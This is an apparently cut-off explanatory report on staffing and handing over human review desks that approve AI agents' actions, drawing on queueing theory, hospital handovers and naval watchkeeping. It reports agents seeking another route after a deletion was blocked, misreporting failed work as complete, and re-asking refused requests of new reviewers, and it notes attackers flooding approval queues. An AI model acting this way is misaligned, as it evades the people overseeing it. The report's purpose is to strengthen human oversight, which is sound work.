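A captain can work out how many crew a ship needs by counting its posts, because the number of posts is the same in a crowded strait as in an empty ocean. At a review desk, approval requests increase with the number of agents, and a company can double its agents far faster than it can hire people to review them. A spare who would solve a ship's staffing problem may not be enough for a desk whose workload keeps rising.

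### Fifty agents and five reviewers

Suppose 50 agents each make 20 tool calls an hour, a tenth of the calls need approval, and reviewers spend an average of two minutes on each request. The desk then receives 100 requests an hour, which is 200 minutes of work, enough to keep 3.33 reviewers continuously busy. Three reviewers could not keep up, while four would be busy 83% of the time and five 67%.

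A formula from robotics gives the same answer. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) describes how to estimate the number of robots one operator can handle. The estimate is the time a robot can run unattended divided by the time it then needs from the operator, plus one. Each agent in the example runs for an average of 28 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, so one reviewer can handle 28/2 + 1 = 15 agents, and 50 agents need 3.33 reviewers. Fifteen agents per reviewer is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that no two agents ever need attention at once.

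Real requests sometimes arrive together, so some have to wait even if reviewers are idle for part of the hour. The Erlang C formula, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges, estimates the wait. Let *a* be the workload (3.33 here), *c* the number of reviewers on duty and *t* the average review time. The chance that a new request finds every reviewer busy is

P = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

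The mean wait, including requests that don't wait, is P × t/(c − a). Going from four reviewers to five cuts the share of requests that wait from 66% to 33%, and the mean wait from 2.0 minutes to 0.4. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most reviews are short but a few are long.

As the workload approaches the number of reviewers, c − a shrinks towards zero and waits rise steeply:

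| Requests per hour | Mean wait, four reviewers | Mean wait, five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| 110 | 4.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 120 | Backlog keeps growing | 1.1 minutes |
| 140 | Backlog keeps growing | 5.0 minutes |
| 145 | Backlog keeps growing | 11.0 minutes |
| 150 | Backlog keeps growing | Backlog keeps growing |

Four reviewers can clear at most 120 requests an hour, and five can clear at most 150. If the fifth is the spare, the desk can absorb an increase in requests of almost half instead of almost a fifth.

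Waits also depend on how much review times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard result in which the wait is proportional to (1 + v)/2, where v is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its mean. In Erlang's formula, v is 1. If nine requests in ten take one minute and the tenth takes eleven, the average is still two minutes, but v is 2.25 and waits are roughly 60% longer. A spare might therefore help most by taking the requests that need investigation, so that one difficult case doesn't delay a dozen easy ones.

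### A surge larger than the spare

Suppose the agents double their requests to 200 an hour for two hours. Five reviewers, including the spare, clear 150 an hour, so 100 requests are waiting when the surge ends. The last of them waits about 40 minutes, and the desk needs two more hours to catch up. Without the spare, 160 requests are waiting, the last of them waits 80 minutes, and catching up takes eight hours, which is longer than a six-hour watch.

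If the doubling is permanent, the desk needs at least seven reviewers on duty, or eight to keep the mean wait under a minute. Each post on shore takes about five full-time people, so going from four posts to eight means hiring about 20.

During a surge, a spare who is deciding requests also can't relieve the other four reviewers for breaks. The airport screeners described earlier lost accuracy over time mainly when images came quickly, so the breaks would stop when the reviewers needed them most. If the spare is already covering for a sick colleague, the desk has only four people to handle the surge.

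### Keeping up by reading less

These figures assume that reviewers keep spending two minutes on each request, but people facing a backlog can read faster. If requests double to 200 an hour and five reviewers cut their reading to one minute per request, their workload returns to 3.33 and the mean wait falls to 0.2 minutes, half of what it was before the surge. A manager who watched only the queue would think the desk had improved, even though reviewers spent half as long on each request.

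Reviewers with less time for each request catch fewer of the bad ones. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors. If two minutes' reading catches 80% of bad requests, one minute would then catch about 55%. With one bad request in every hundred, the desk would let through one every five hours before the surge and almost one an hour after it. Doubling the number of agents would more than quadruple the number of bad actions approved. The real curve may be gentler, since the English breast-screening experts sped up during a run of cases without missing more cancers. But the effect of an agent's command can be hidden in a single detail that a hurried reader could easily miss.

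Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a perfectly rational reviewer would check fewer items when the queue is busy. Their reviewer glances at each piece of AI output, judges how likely it is to be wrong, and checks it only if that probability exceeds θ/(κK). Here θ is the value of a unit of the reviewer's time, κ is how effectively checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. When the queue is long, every minute spent on one item delays all the others, so θ rises and the threshold rises with it. In one of their calculations, risky output became more common, the extra checking congested the queue, and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would then pass an item with a 20% chance of being wrong without checking it, though they would have checked it before the queue became congested.

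This model leaves out fatigue and boredom, so sleep and breaks wouldn't change the result. A spare would help by shortening the queue, but only while the spare's extra capacity lasted.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where review work grew this way. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double completed pull requests per person within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month.

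The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which means that the count understates the extra reading. The company made up much of the difference with software:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier level | Level after the increase |
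|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, so almost all the extra work went into silent approvals. A reviewer may still read a change carefully before approving it silently, and the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that many defects don't lead to reversals and that the reversal rate is a poor measure of whether the code will be hard to maintain.

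Volume probably contributed more to the thinner review than trust in AI did. When the researchers compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments. On GitHub, by contrast, Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between how long a pull request waited and whether the reviewer approved it. Backlog and habituation may both reduce scrutiny, with their relative effects varying by workplace.

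If it were steady, a threefold rise in about 14 months would take the illustrative desk from 100 requests an hour to its limit of 150 in about five months. By then the fifth reviewer would be a regular member of the watch, leaving no spare. A company that plans to add agents should therefore expect a spare to give it a few months to recruit reviewers or cut the number of requests.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

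Sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe if that person has too many to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. It uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should never run. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and a simulated reviewer decided the rest.

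This reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of requests, which Turan calls the reviewer's capacity. After that, each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review, while a low one wears the reviewer out. The safest setting was in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
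|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation involved no people, and Turan acknowledges that its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer is also too good at the start. Anthropic's human testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulation shows how the best setting depends on fatigue, but its percentages are a poor guide to what a company should expect.

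The model also has only one reviewer, who never recovers. Suppose instead that several reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, divide all 125 actions equally, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. By Turan's formula, two reviewers would let through about 23% of the dangerous actions and four would let through less than 2%, compared with 42% for a single reviewer at the safest setting. The model therefore supports limiting how many requests each person on a staffed desk decides, and a spare who takes a share of the queue is one way to do that.

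Another of Turan's results is relevant to the choice of spare. Three simulated reviewers, language models instructed to be either cautious, pragmatic or strict about rules, classified the same 125 actions. Their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. If human reviewers differed as much, whether a request was approved would depend on who was on watch, and the standard would change whenever one reviewer relieved another.

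Somebody who wants a harmful action approved could also flood a queue on purpose, so a desk should treat an unexplained surge as a possible attack and slow the agents down while someone finds the cause.

### Oversight saturation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, calls the general problem "oversight saturation", meaning that agents act faster and at greater scale than their human overseers can follow. Overload then leads to the misplaced trust, reflexive approval and loss of skill described earlier. According to the framework, saturation can go unnoticed long before it causes a particular failure. The approval log would look normal throughout, because a person would still have approved every action.

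Reid and colleagues recommend that companies set a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. They suggest tracking how long requests have been waiting, approvals per hour, the time reviewers spend on each request and how often they overrule the agent. When the load passes the limit, the company must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A spare lets the company add a reviewer at short notice, but only once, while it can keep agents slowed or paused for as long as the surge lasts.

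If the illustrative desk limited each reviewer to 25 requests an hour, five reviewers could handle 125. If the company then doubled its agents to 100, it could run only 62 at a time and would have to pause the other 38. The people who want more agents would then see the effect of having too few reviewers, which hurried reading hides.

A cap works only if managers accept the delay. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a system for reviewing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences. In its equation, the backlog carried into the next period is the old backlog plus new work minus the reviewers' capacity, or zero if that is negative. Reviewers never work beyond their capacity, and whatever they can't finish waits. If an institution admits work up to its estimated capacity and insists on finishing all of it, reviewers are overloaded whenever the work is underestimated. The paper also sets a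 separate limit on its route for exceptions, because otherwise a second queue forms there. A lane for "urgent" requests at a review desk would have the same weakness, since every agent's owner has a reason to use it.

### The argument for fewer approvals

Some security specialists think companies should stop relying on repeated human approval. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, who says that people asked to approve agents' actions over and over will do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but to fewer after weeks of false ones.

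If Brandwine is right, a rotation only changes which person is getting worse at reviewing. Amazon prefers to restrict what agents can do. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions, which is narrowed for each task. Every agent has its own identity, so the log records which employee it acted for, and that employee remains responsible for the result.

Others have taken similar positions. The Next Web quotes a Google Cloud executive who describes AI-led cybersecurity "overseen by humans", and reports IBM's warning that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) covered the same argument at the Black Hat security conference in August. In November Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, asked for stricter controls, access limits and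 continuous monitoring of agents, according to Skai.gr's *AWS* (2026). He also thinks safety can't depend on an "emergency brake", according to Moore's *Get the foundation right* (2026).

People can supervise more machines if they don't approve every step. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study in which an operator chose tactics and the vehicles carried them out. The operator could manage the whole swarm, though the demands were higher than ideal at critical moments.

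Amazon also has a commercial reason to argue against human checkpoints. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon sells the services on which its customers run agents, and that reviewing every action would slow those agents to human speed. Yet Amazon itself added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

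Neither point refutes Brandwine's claim about repetition. His account fits the falling catch rate of Anthropic's testers, but most of their prompts were trivial, so their results support removing the trivial prompts more strongly than removing the reviewer.

Technical limits have gaps too. Brandwine describes an agent that was supposed to upgrade a database and became fixed on deleting and recreating it. When the system denied it permission, the agent looked for another way to do the same thing. Explaining to the agent that deletion would disrupt a live service worked much better, but an explanation is only advice. A firm limit has to block every route to the harmful result, so whoever sets it has to think of those routes in advance.

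### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

Limits can forbid actions that are never acceptable, but some dangerous actions are occasionally necessary. Companies do need to delete customer records and pay large invoices. The practical reply to Brandwine is to let software handle most requests and keep people for the decisions in which a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. A simple version looks like this:

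| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Renaming a draft file: allow and record | Sending a routine meeting reminder: allow within fixed limits and check a sample |
| **High stakes** | Changing a setting on a live website: check automatically, with a person ready to reverse it | Deleting customer records: hold for a reviewer |

The last group may be very small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, eight of the 1,000 calls that the example's 50 agents make each hour would be irreversible. Three reviewers could spend ten minutes on each, five times as long as the original five reviewers had, with a mean wait of about a minute. They would still be free for more than half of the watch. The desk would need two fewer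 posts, which on shore saves about ten full-time jobs.

That estimate is probably too low for a real desk. A language model classified the calls one at a time, and nearly half came from software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy. The estimate also counts only irreversible actions, while Reid and colleagues would also send people any action that is high-impact, novel or directed outside the organisation, or about which the system has low confidence. A series of individually harmless actions can add up to something serious. A change is only reversible in practice if somebody notices the problem in time, so high-stakes actions that go ahead automatically still need monitoring.

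Automatic sorting will also make mistakes. To catch every dangerous action in Turan's difficult examples, the scoring system had to send the reviewer practically all the safe ones too. Sorting by reversibility should be easier than judging whether an agent's action is wise, because reversibility often depends on which tool the agent uses. The company can also change the tools. If "delete" moves records to a store that keeps them for 30 days, and outgoing payments wait an hour before they leave the bank, many actions that would have needed approval become easy to undo.

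An alert reviewer is most valuable for the requests that remain. Each needs a proper investigation, but the reviewer may have spent the previous half hour at a quiet screen. A spare has a clearer purpose at this desk than at one with 100 requests an hour, because with only eight an hour, one person can leave for a break or an investigation without the queue growing too long, and a second qualified person is available when a decision is too consequential for one person to make alone.

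## Handing over agent work from one reviewer to the next

The few serious requests that reach a reviewer after good filtering are the hardest to judge without knowing what the agent did earlier. A reviewer builds up that knowledge over several hours, and it is lost to the next reviewer at the end of the watch unless somebody passes it on. Every rotation creates such handovers, and a spare relief who covers breaks creates more.

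### A naval relief, step by step

In *Standard Organization and Regulations of the U.S. Navy*, the U.S. Navy (2012) warns that a crew's ability to handle emergencies and make tactical decisions drops significantly while one watch replaces another. It prescribes the relief in this order:

1. The relief arrives half an hour before the hour, inspects the station and reads the log back to their own last watch. After a longer absence, they read the previous three watches.
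2. With the watch supervisor's permission, the relief reports, "Ready to relieve."
3. The person on watch gives a status report, and the relief tours the station.
4. The person on watch completes the briefing, including orders that nobody has carried out yet and events expected soon, and answers questions.
5. Once fully satisfied, the relief says, "I relieve you." Responsibility passes at that moment, and the other person answers, "I stand relieved."
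6. The relief reports the change to the supervisor. The person leaving completes and signs the log before going.

Crews may shorten the preparation in quiet periods but may not change the sequence. The outgoing watchstander and the relief are both responsible for making sure the relief knows about anything unusual, so the outgoing watchstander can't excuse an omission by saying the relief never asked. Two key people in the same area may never hand over at the same time. Ordinary watchstanders change 15 minutes before their supervisors, so that somebody who knows the situation is in charge if a machine fails during the handover.

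If something is seriously wrong, a relieving officer must refuse to take over until the captain or another authority has given guidance. In Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *OICNW 2 2F*, an assessment for trainee merchant deck officers, the candidate must not hand over the watch while manoeuvring to avoid a hazard, and must tell the master if they doubt the relieving officer's competence.

A review desk can copy most of this. The approval system could have an "I relieve you" button that transfers approval authority from one named person to another, so that the log always shows who was responsible. Three posts could change reviewers at ten-minute intervals instead of all at once. A reviewer who is investigating a request should finish before leaving. Unlike a ship, which has to keep steering during the relief, the desk can hold consequential requests for a few minutes.

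Even a careful handover can go wrong, so the U.S. Navy's submarine newsletter warns that "additional watch reliefs add risk". The Naval Postgraduate School lists more frequent turnovers as a disadvantage of three-hour watches and advises ships to adopt a "crisp" turnover policy. Neither source estimates the size of the risk. The best figures come from hospitals, where researchers have measured the effects of better handovers between doctors.

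### Evidence from hospitals

Amy Starmer and her colleagues at Boston Children's Hospital developed a handover routine called I-PASS. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the doctor taking over repeats the main points back to show what they have understood, whereas a naval relief only has to feel fully informed.

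*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a test of the routine on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then recorded errors during the same six months of the year as before. Nurses looked for possible errors in 10,740 admissions, and two doctors classified each possible error without knowing which period it came from.

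| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The doctors' spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

Better handovers may not have caused the whole drop. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements could have contributed, and the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started. Harm that didn't involve an error hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring because a general decline in reporting would probably have reduced that too. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved at all nine. At two of the other three, the error rate rose, though not significantly. The programme also combined the mnemonic with workshops,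 role-playing, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so a company that copied only the mnemonic might benefit much less.

Starmer, Spector and O'Toole took the programme to 32 hospitals, some of them treating adults (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2022). The share of spoken handovers with all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and of written ones from 10% to 74%. According to Patient Safety Solutions, major harm related to handovers fell by 47.1% and minor harm by 46.9%. These figures cover only harm that somebody linked to a handover, so they aren't comparable with the 30% in the first study. They are also weaker evidence, because the reports of harm came from surveys of residents, the junior doctors whom the programme was training (ACP Hospitalist, *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation*,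 2022).

Better handovers don't always lead to measurably better results for patients. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that eight of the nine handover elements they checked were still better 18 months after the programme began. Readmissions and several complications did not change significantly, although these depend on much besides the handover. The hospital evidence is good enough to justify a structured briefing at a review desk, because the briefing takes little time, but not to predict how many mistaken approvals it would prevent.

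### What the next reviewer needs to know

An agent's task can outlast several watches. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes work that takes hours or days, which the agent has to do in separate sessions. It compares these sessions to shifts worked by engineers who each arrive with no memory of the previous shift. If an agent starts a new session just as the reviewers change, neither the agent nor the new reviewer will know why the work was done the way it was. The Navy's rule against simultaneous handovers should apply here too, so agents shouldn't start new sessions during a change of watch.

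Suppose an agent is spending two days moving a company's customer records to a new database. The incoming reviewer needs five kinds of information:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| The task and its limits | Copy all customer records to the new database and leave the old one intact |
| Actions already approved | Copying the records from 2020 onwards |
| Requests refused, and why | Deleting the old records, because nobody has checked the copies |
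| Permissions still open | Write access to the new database until 18:00 |
| Anything odd | The agent twice described a failed copy as complete |

Open permissions are easy to overlook because they generate no further requests. Until 18:00 this agent can change the new database without asking anyone, and a reviewer who sees only the queue wouldn't know. Unexplained oddities are also worth passing on, because the next watch may see something that explains them.

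Most of the handover should be in writing before the reviewers start talking. A U.S. Navy training manual on the Navy Advancement website lists 22 things for an officer to consider before taking a deck watch in port, from the depth of the water to the visitors on board. According to the manual, officers can find the basic information in a folder on the quarterdeck. A review desk needs written records even more than a ship does, because a spoken briefing on 50 agents, at two and a half minutes each, would last over two hours. Discussing only the agents with a refusal, an open permission or something odd would take 15 minutes if there were six of them.

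The incoming reviewer may misunderstand even a complete record. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, point out that a person who finds an explanation clear may not have understood it. They propose "tested handover" as a design pattern, though they illustrate their approach only with hypothetical cases. An outgoing reviewer could test understanding by asking what the incoming reviewer would do if the agent asked again to delete the old records.

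A question about a decision is probably a better test of a handover than a question about a fact. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave AI models 1,039 tasks that required taking over unfinished work. Structured records helped all six models find relevant evidence and helped most of them continue the work, but the models that were best at finding evidence were not the best at continuing. Likewise, the people who are best at finding evidence may not be the best at continuing the work.

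### Why a refusal must bind the next reviewer

An agent can repeat a refused request after the watch changes, and the new reviewer may not know about the refusal. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of approving a bad request. If the agent can put it to three reviewers in turn, the chance that one of them approves it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. In that case, rotation makes review less safe, because each change of reviewer gives the agent another try.

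Navies treat such decisions as orders that stay in force after the person on watch is relieved. A sentry must pass on all orders to the next sentry. Under the University of Washington's *Bridge Watch Turnover* (2021), a procedure for a research ship, the watch officer reviews and signs any night orders from the master, and the ship keeps them for at least 60 days. Incoming reviewers could sign the list of current refusals in the same way.

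A refusal can fail to prevent an action even if the next person reads about it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, ran 1,296 simulated office tasks in which a reviewing agent correctly noticed that an action still needed an approval. An AI model then wrote a handover, and another agent acted on it. When the handover stated in full that the action was blocked, the acting agent never took a forbidden action. When it left the missing approval for the next agent to resolve, the acting agent took one in 60.8% of cases. When it mentioned a similar case or an earlier exception, so that past approval took the place of current permission, the figure was 24.2%.

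In one comparison, the researchers repaired weakened handovers by restoring four facts: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can decide, and what the agent may do instead. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% of cases to zero. The instruction to stop mattered most. Forbidden actions occurred in 7.0% of cases when the researchers left out only that instruction, and in none when they left out only one of the other facts.

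These experiments involved no people, and the acting agents had instructions to proceed despite a mere caveat, which must have raised the failure rates. A human reviewer might stop to ask. Still, the four facts fit in a short note: "Do not delete the old records until the database owner has checked the copies. Until then, the agent may make them read-only."

A binding refusal can be mistaken, or circumstances can change, so the person named in the note should be able to lift it once the condition is met, with a recorded reason. Approvals should carry over much less easily than refusals. For example, permission to delete one table at noon is not a reason to delete a similar table that night.

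### The agent's account of its own work

The quickest briefing would be a summary from the agent, which may have records of the whole task. But models judge their own work too favourably. Osmani observes in *Long-running Agents* that they too often answer "yes" when asked whether they are done. An attacker who has misled the agent can also shape its summary, as they can a single approval request. Even without an attacker, summaries can weaken a stop. In one set of tests by Sun and colleagues, light summarising weakened a quarter of the stops, and an ordinary handover weakened all of them.

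The approval system should instead copy the approvals, refusals and open permissions from its log. The outgoing reviewer can add reasons and note anything unusual. The agent can describe its progress in a section clearly labeled as its own account, and the incoming reviewer should check at least one of its claims independently. For the database move, that might mean counting the records in the new database.

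### Fresh eyes and lost context

Even after a good briefing, the person taking over knows less than the person leaving. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes how a doctor taking over at night is responsible for more patients than during the day, most of them unfamiliar, with less supervision from senior colleagues. A night reviewer of agent work could easily be in the same position.

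Losing context is most dangerous when harm builds up over several requests. An agent might ask to read customer records in the morning, compress a file at noon and send an attachment in the evening. A reviewer who saw all three requests might recognise a data leak, but if each request went to a different reviewer, each could approve a step that looked harmless.

But a newcomer may also notice what the last reviewer has stopped questioning. The person who approved the first two steps has already decided that they were reasonable, and may have got used to the agent's habits. A newcomer might ask why a database agent needs to send email at all. Nobody seems to have measured whether this benefit outweighs the loss of context when people review agents' requests. If the requests are unconnected, little context is lost when the reviewer changes, but on a two-day task the loss could easily outweigh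 the benefit.

The naval sequence can provide some of both, because the relief reads the log before hearing the briefing. An incoming reviewer could write down what the agent appears to be doing, and anything surprising about it, before the outgoing reviewer explains. Hearing a confident explanation first may make it harder to notice what was strange.

Hospitals faced a similar trade-off when they limited junior doctors' hours, which reduced fatigue but increased the number of handovers. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* suggests combining shorter hours with better handovers to reduce errors from both fatigue and handovers. A review desk that adds breaks should also improve its handovers.

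### Counting the handovers

At a desk with three posts that runs around the clock, each post changes hands once per watch if no one takes a break. If a spare gives every reviewer one break, each post changes hands twice more, when the spare takes over and when the reviewer returns. The last column shows the roster described earlier, in which four people share three posts, with one relief every half hour during the watch.

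| Length of watch | Handovers per day without breaks | With one break per reviewer | With a relief every half hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 24 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 hours | 12 | 36 | 56 |
| 8 hours | 9 | 27 | 54 |

Longer watches reduce handovers substantially if there are no breaks, but hardly at all if reliefs take place every half hour. A six-hour watch with one break per reviewer has more handovers than a three-hour watch with no breaks, though many of them are easier because a reviewer who returns to the same post after half an hour needs to catch up only on that half hour. In the half-hourly roster, people return to a different post. That does little harm if every post draws unconnected requests from a shared queue, but it would be a poor choice if each post is assigned its own long-running agents.

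Facts can also get lost when one reviewer briefs the next. Suppose reviewers brief each other only by talking, and each handover has a 5% chance of losing a particular fact. After 24 hours, the chance that the current reviewer still knows it is 66% (0.95⁸) with three-hour watches, 81% with six-hour watches and 86% with eight-hour watches. A written log removes most of this difference because every reviewer can read the original entry.

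Short watches also require more preparation in total. Arriving half an hour early adds 17% to a three-hour watch but only 6% to an eight-hour one, and that time comes out of the reviewer's rest. The U.S. Navy's submarine newsletter advises crews to count preparation when calculating how long people can sleep, and not to wake anyone earlier than necessary.

When watches last six hours and each reviewer takes one break, a spare takes part in 24 of the 36 daily handovers. During each watch, the spare takes over three posts in turn and hands each one back, which makes the job harder than an ordinary reviewer's. A company that gives this job to its least experienced person would be putting that person in charge when reviewers are most likely to lose track of what the agents are doing.

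## Qualifying the relief and testing the reviewers

A spare who relieves three reviewers during one watch has to be able to do all three of their jobs. If the spare is qualified for only two, the third reviewer gets no breaks and has no cover when ill.

### How sailors qualify for a post

The U.S. Navy uses Personnel Qualification Standards, workbooks that set out what a sailor must know and do before standing a particular watch. The Navy's *Personnel Qualification Standards (PQS) Program* (2005), an instruction to commanders, limited each workbook to the minimum needed to qualify. A trainee may have to explain a task's steps, the reasons for them, the coordination and precautions involved, and any follow-up, and then perform the task. On a workbook page for a shop recordskeeper, published by Navy Exchange, each task has its own line for a signature and date.

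The person who signs is a qualifier, an acknowledged expert in that area. A training manual on the Navy Advancement website tells qualifiers to help their shipmates but warns them, in capital letters, not to give their signatures away.

Cross-qualification means qualifying somebody for a post outside their usual job. The Naval Postgraduate School suggests it as a way to make watchbills more flexible, and a spare who covers several kinds of post needs it. Staying in practice is difficult, because a spare who gives three reviewers a half-hour break each during a six-hour watch spends only half an hour at each post, while the regular reviewer spends five and a half hours there.

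### The collision of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

The sequence appears in the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. At 5:19 a.m. the captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble steering and controlling speed at the same time. He ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the throttles from the next seat, but the crew accidentally moved the steering there too. The helmsman didn't know this and reported that he had lost steering, although the steering worked throughout. He had been holding the rudder slightly to the right, and when it returned to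 the centre, the ship began turning left. The captain ordered less speed, but the throttles were no longer linked, so the lee helmsman slowed only one of the two propeller shafts and the turn tightened. The ships collided at about 5:24.

Three important members of the bridge watch (the lee helmsman, the boatswain's mate of the watch and the junior officer of the deck) were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which was under repair. The watchbill listed all three as qualified. But the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017) found that the boatswain's mate and the junior officer had qualification dates that matched the day they reported aboard, and that neither had requalified on the new ship. The lee helmsman had qualified within a few weeks of arriving. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* reports that Singapore's investigators found that the two ships' steering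 controls were "significantly different" and that nobody had compensated for this.

A stricter qualifier might not have caught the problem. The task that went wrong was transferring steering and engine control between stations, and the McCain's version of the standard didn't require anyone to show that they could do it, according to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the official reports.

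The loans were only part of the cause. The helmsman belonged to the McCain's own crew, and the senior officer responsible for training standards didn't understand the transfer procedure either. The U.S. Navy has said that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to use the console in a steering emergency. The NTSB, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker, also faulted the touch screen's design and written procedures that left out the steps for a transfer. In all four of the Navy's major accidents that year, the *Comprehensive Review* found people who were qualified for their posts but not proficient at them.

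The bridge crew were also very tired. The 14 people there had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep, and the lee helmsman had not slept the night before, according to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019). The executive officer and navigator wanted the sea and anchor detail, a larger team with specialised qualifications, in place by five o'clock, but the captain put it off until six, partly to let people sleep. The delay left less proficient people, who were also exhausted, at the controls in a crowded strait. The U.S. Navy concluded that a collision would have been unlikely if the captain had called the team in time.

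Several watchstanders were also relieving one another for meals when the captain gave his order, and the U.S. Navy found that this made the order harder to carry out. A review desk should therefore suspend breaks while reviewers are dealing with an emergency or changing who controls what.

In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the NTSB afterwards recommended that sailors demonstrate proficiency in transferring control and that the Navy adopt rest standards. But a standard doesn't guarantee rest. Watch teams must now have the chance to sleep seven and a half hours a day, but deck watchstanders on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman reported getting two to four hours before its 2025 collision, according to Military Times' *Navy report on Truman crash cites fatigue, poor seamanship as factors*.

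### What a reviewer should have to show

A review desk could write a similar standard for each queue. The reviewer would perform every task in a practice copy of the real approval system while a qualified colleague watched. For example:

| Queue | The reviewer must know | The reviewer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Which live services depend on the code, and how to undo a release | Find a destructive command inside a routine script, and reverse a faulty change |
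| Payments | Who may authorise what, and which transfers the bank can recall | Stop an invoice with altered bank details, and check them by calling a number already on file |
| Medical actions | Safe doses, interactions, and where the patient's record may be out of date | Catch a dose ten times too high and a correct order for the wrong patient, and reach the responsible doctor |

An experienced programmer might learn to check payments in a few weeks, but no short course would prepare them to judge a dose. A company with all three queues probably needs a separate clinical spare, or must let medical requests wait when its clinician is away. Waiting may be dangerous for a patient, so only requests for non-urgent treatment can wait.

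Every reviewer should also show that they can pause an agent, cancel a permission that is still open and transfer a queue to a colleague. These tasks correspond to moving the steering on a ship, and people seldom practise them on ordinary days. A qualification should lapse when the approval screen changes substantially, or after a few months away from the queue. Reviewers on loan from another office should requalify before they decide anything alone, however experienced they are.

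### Testing with known bad requests

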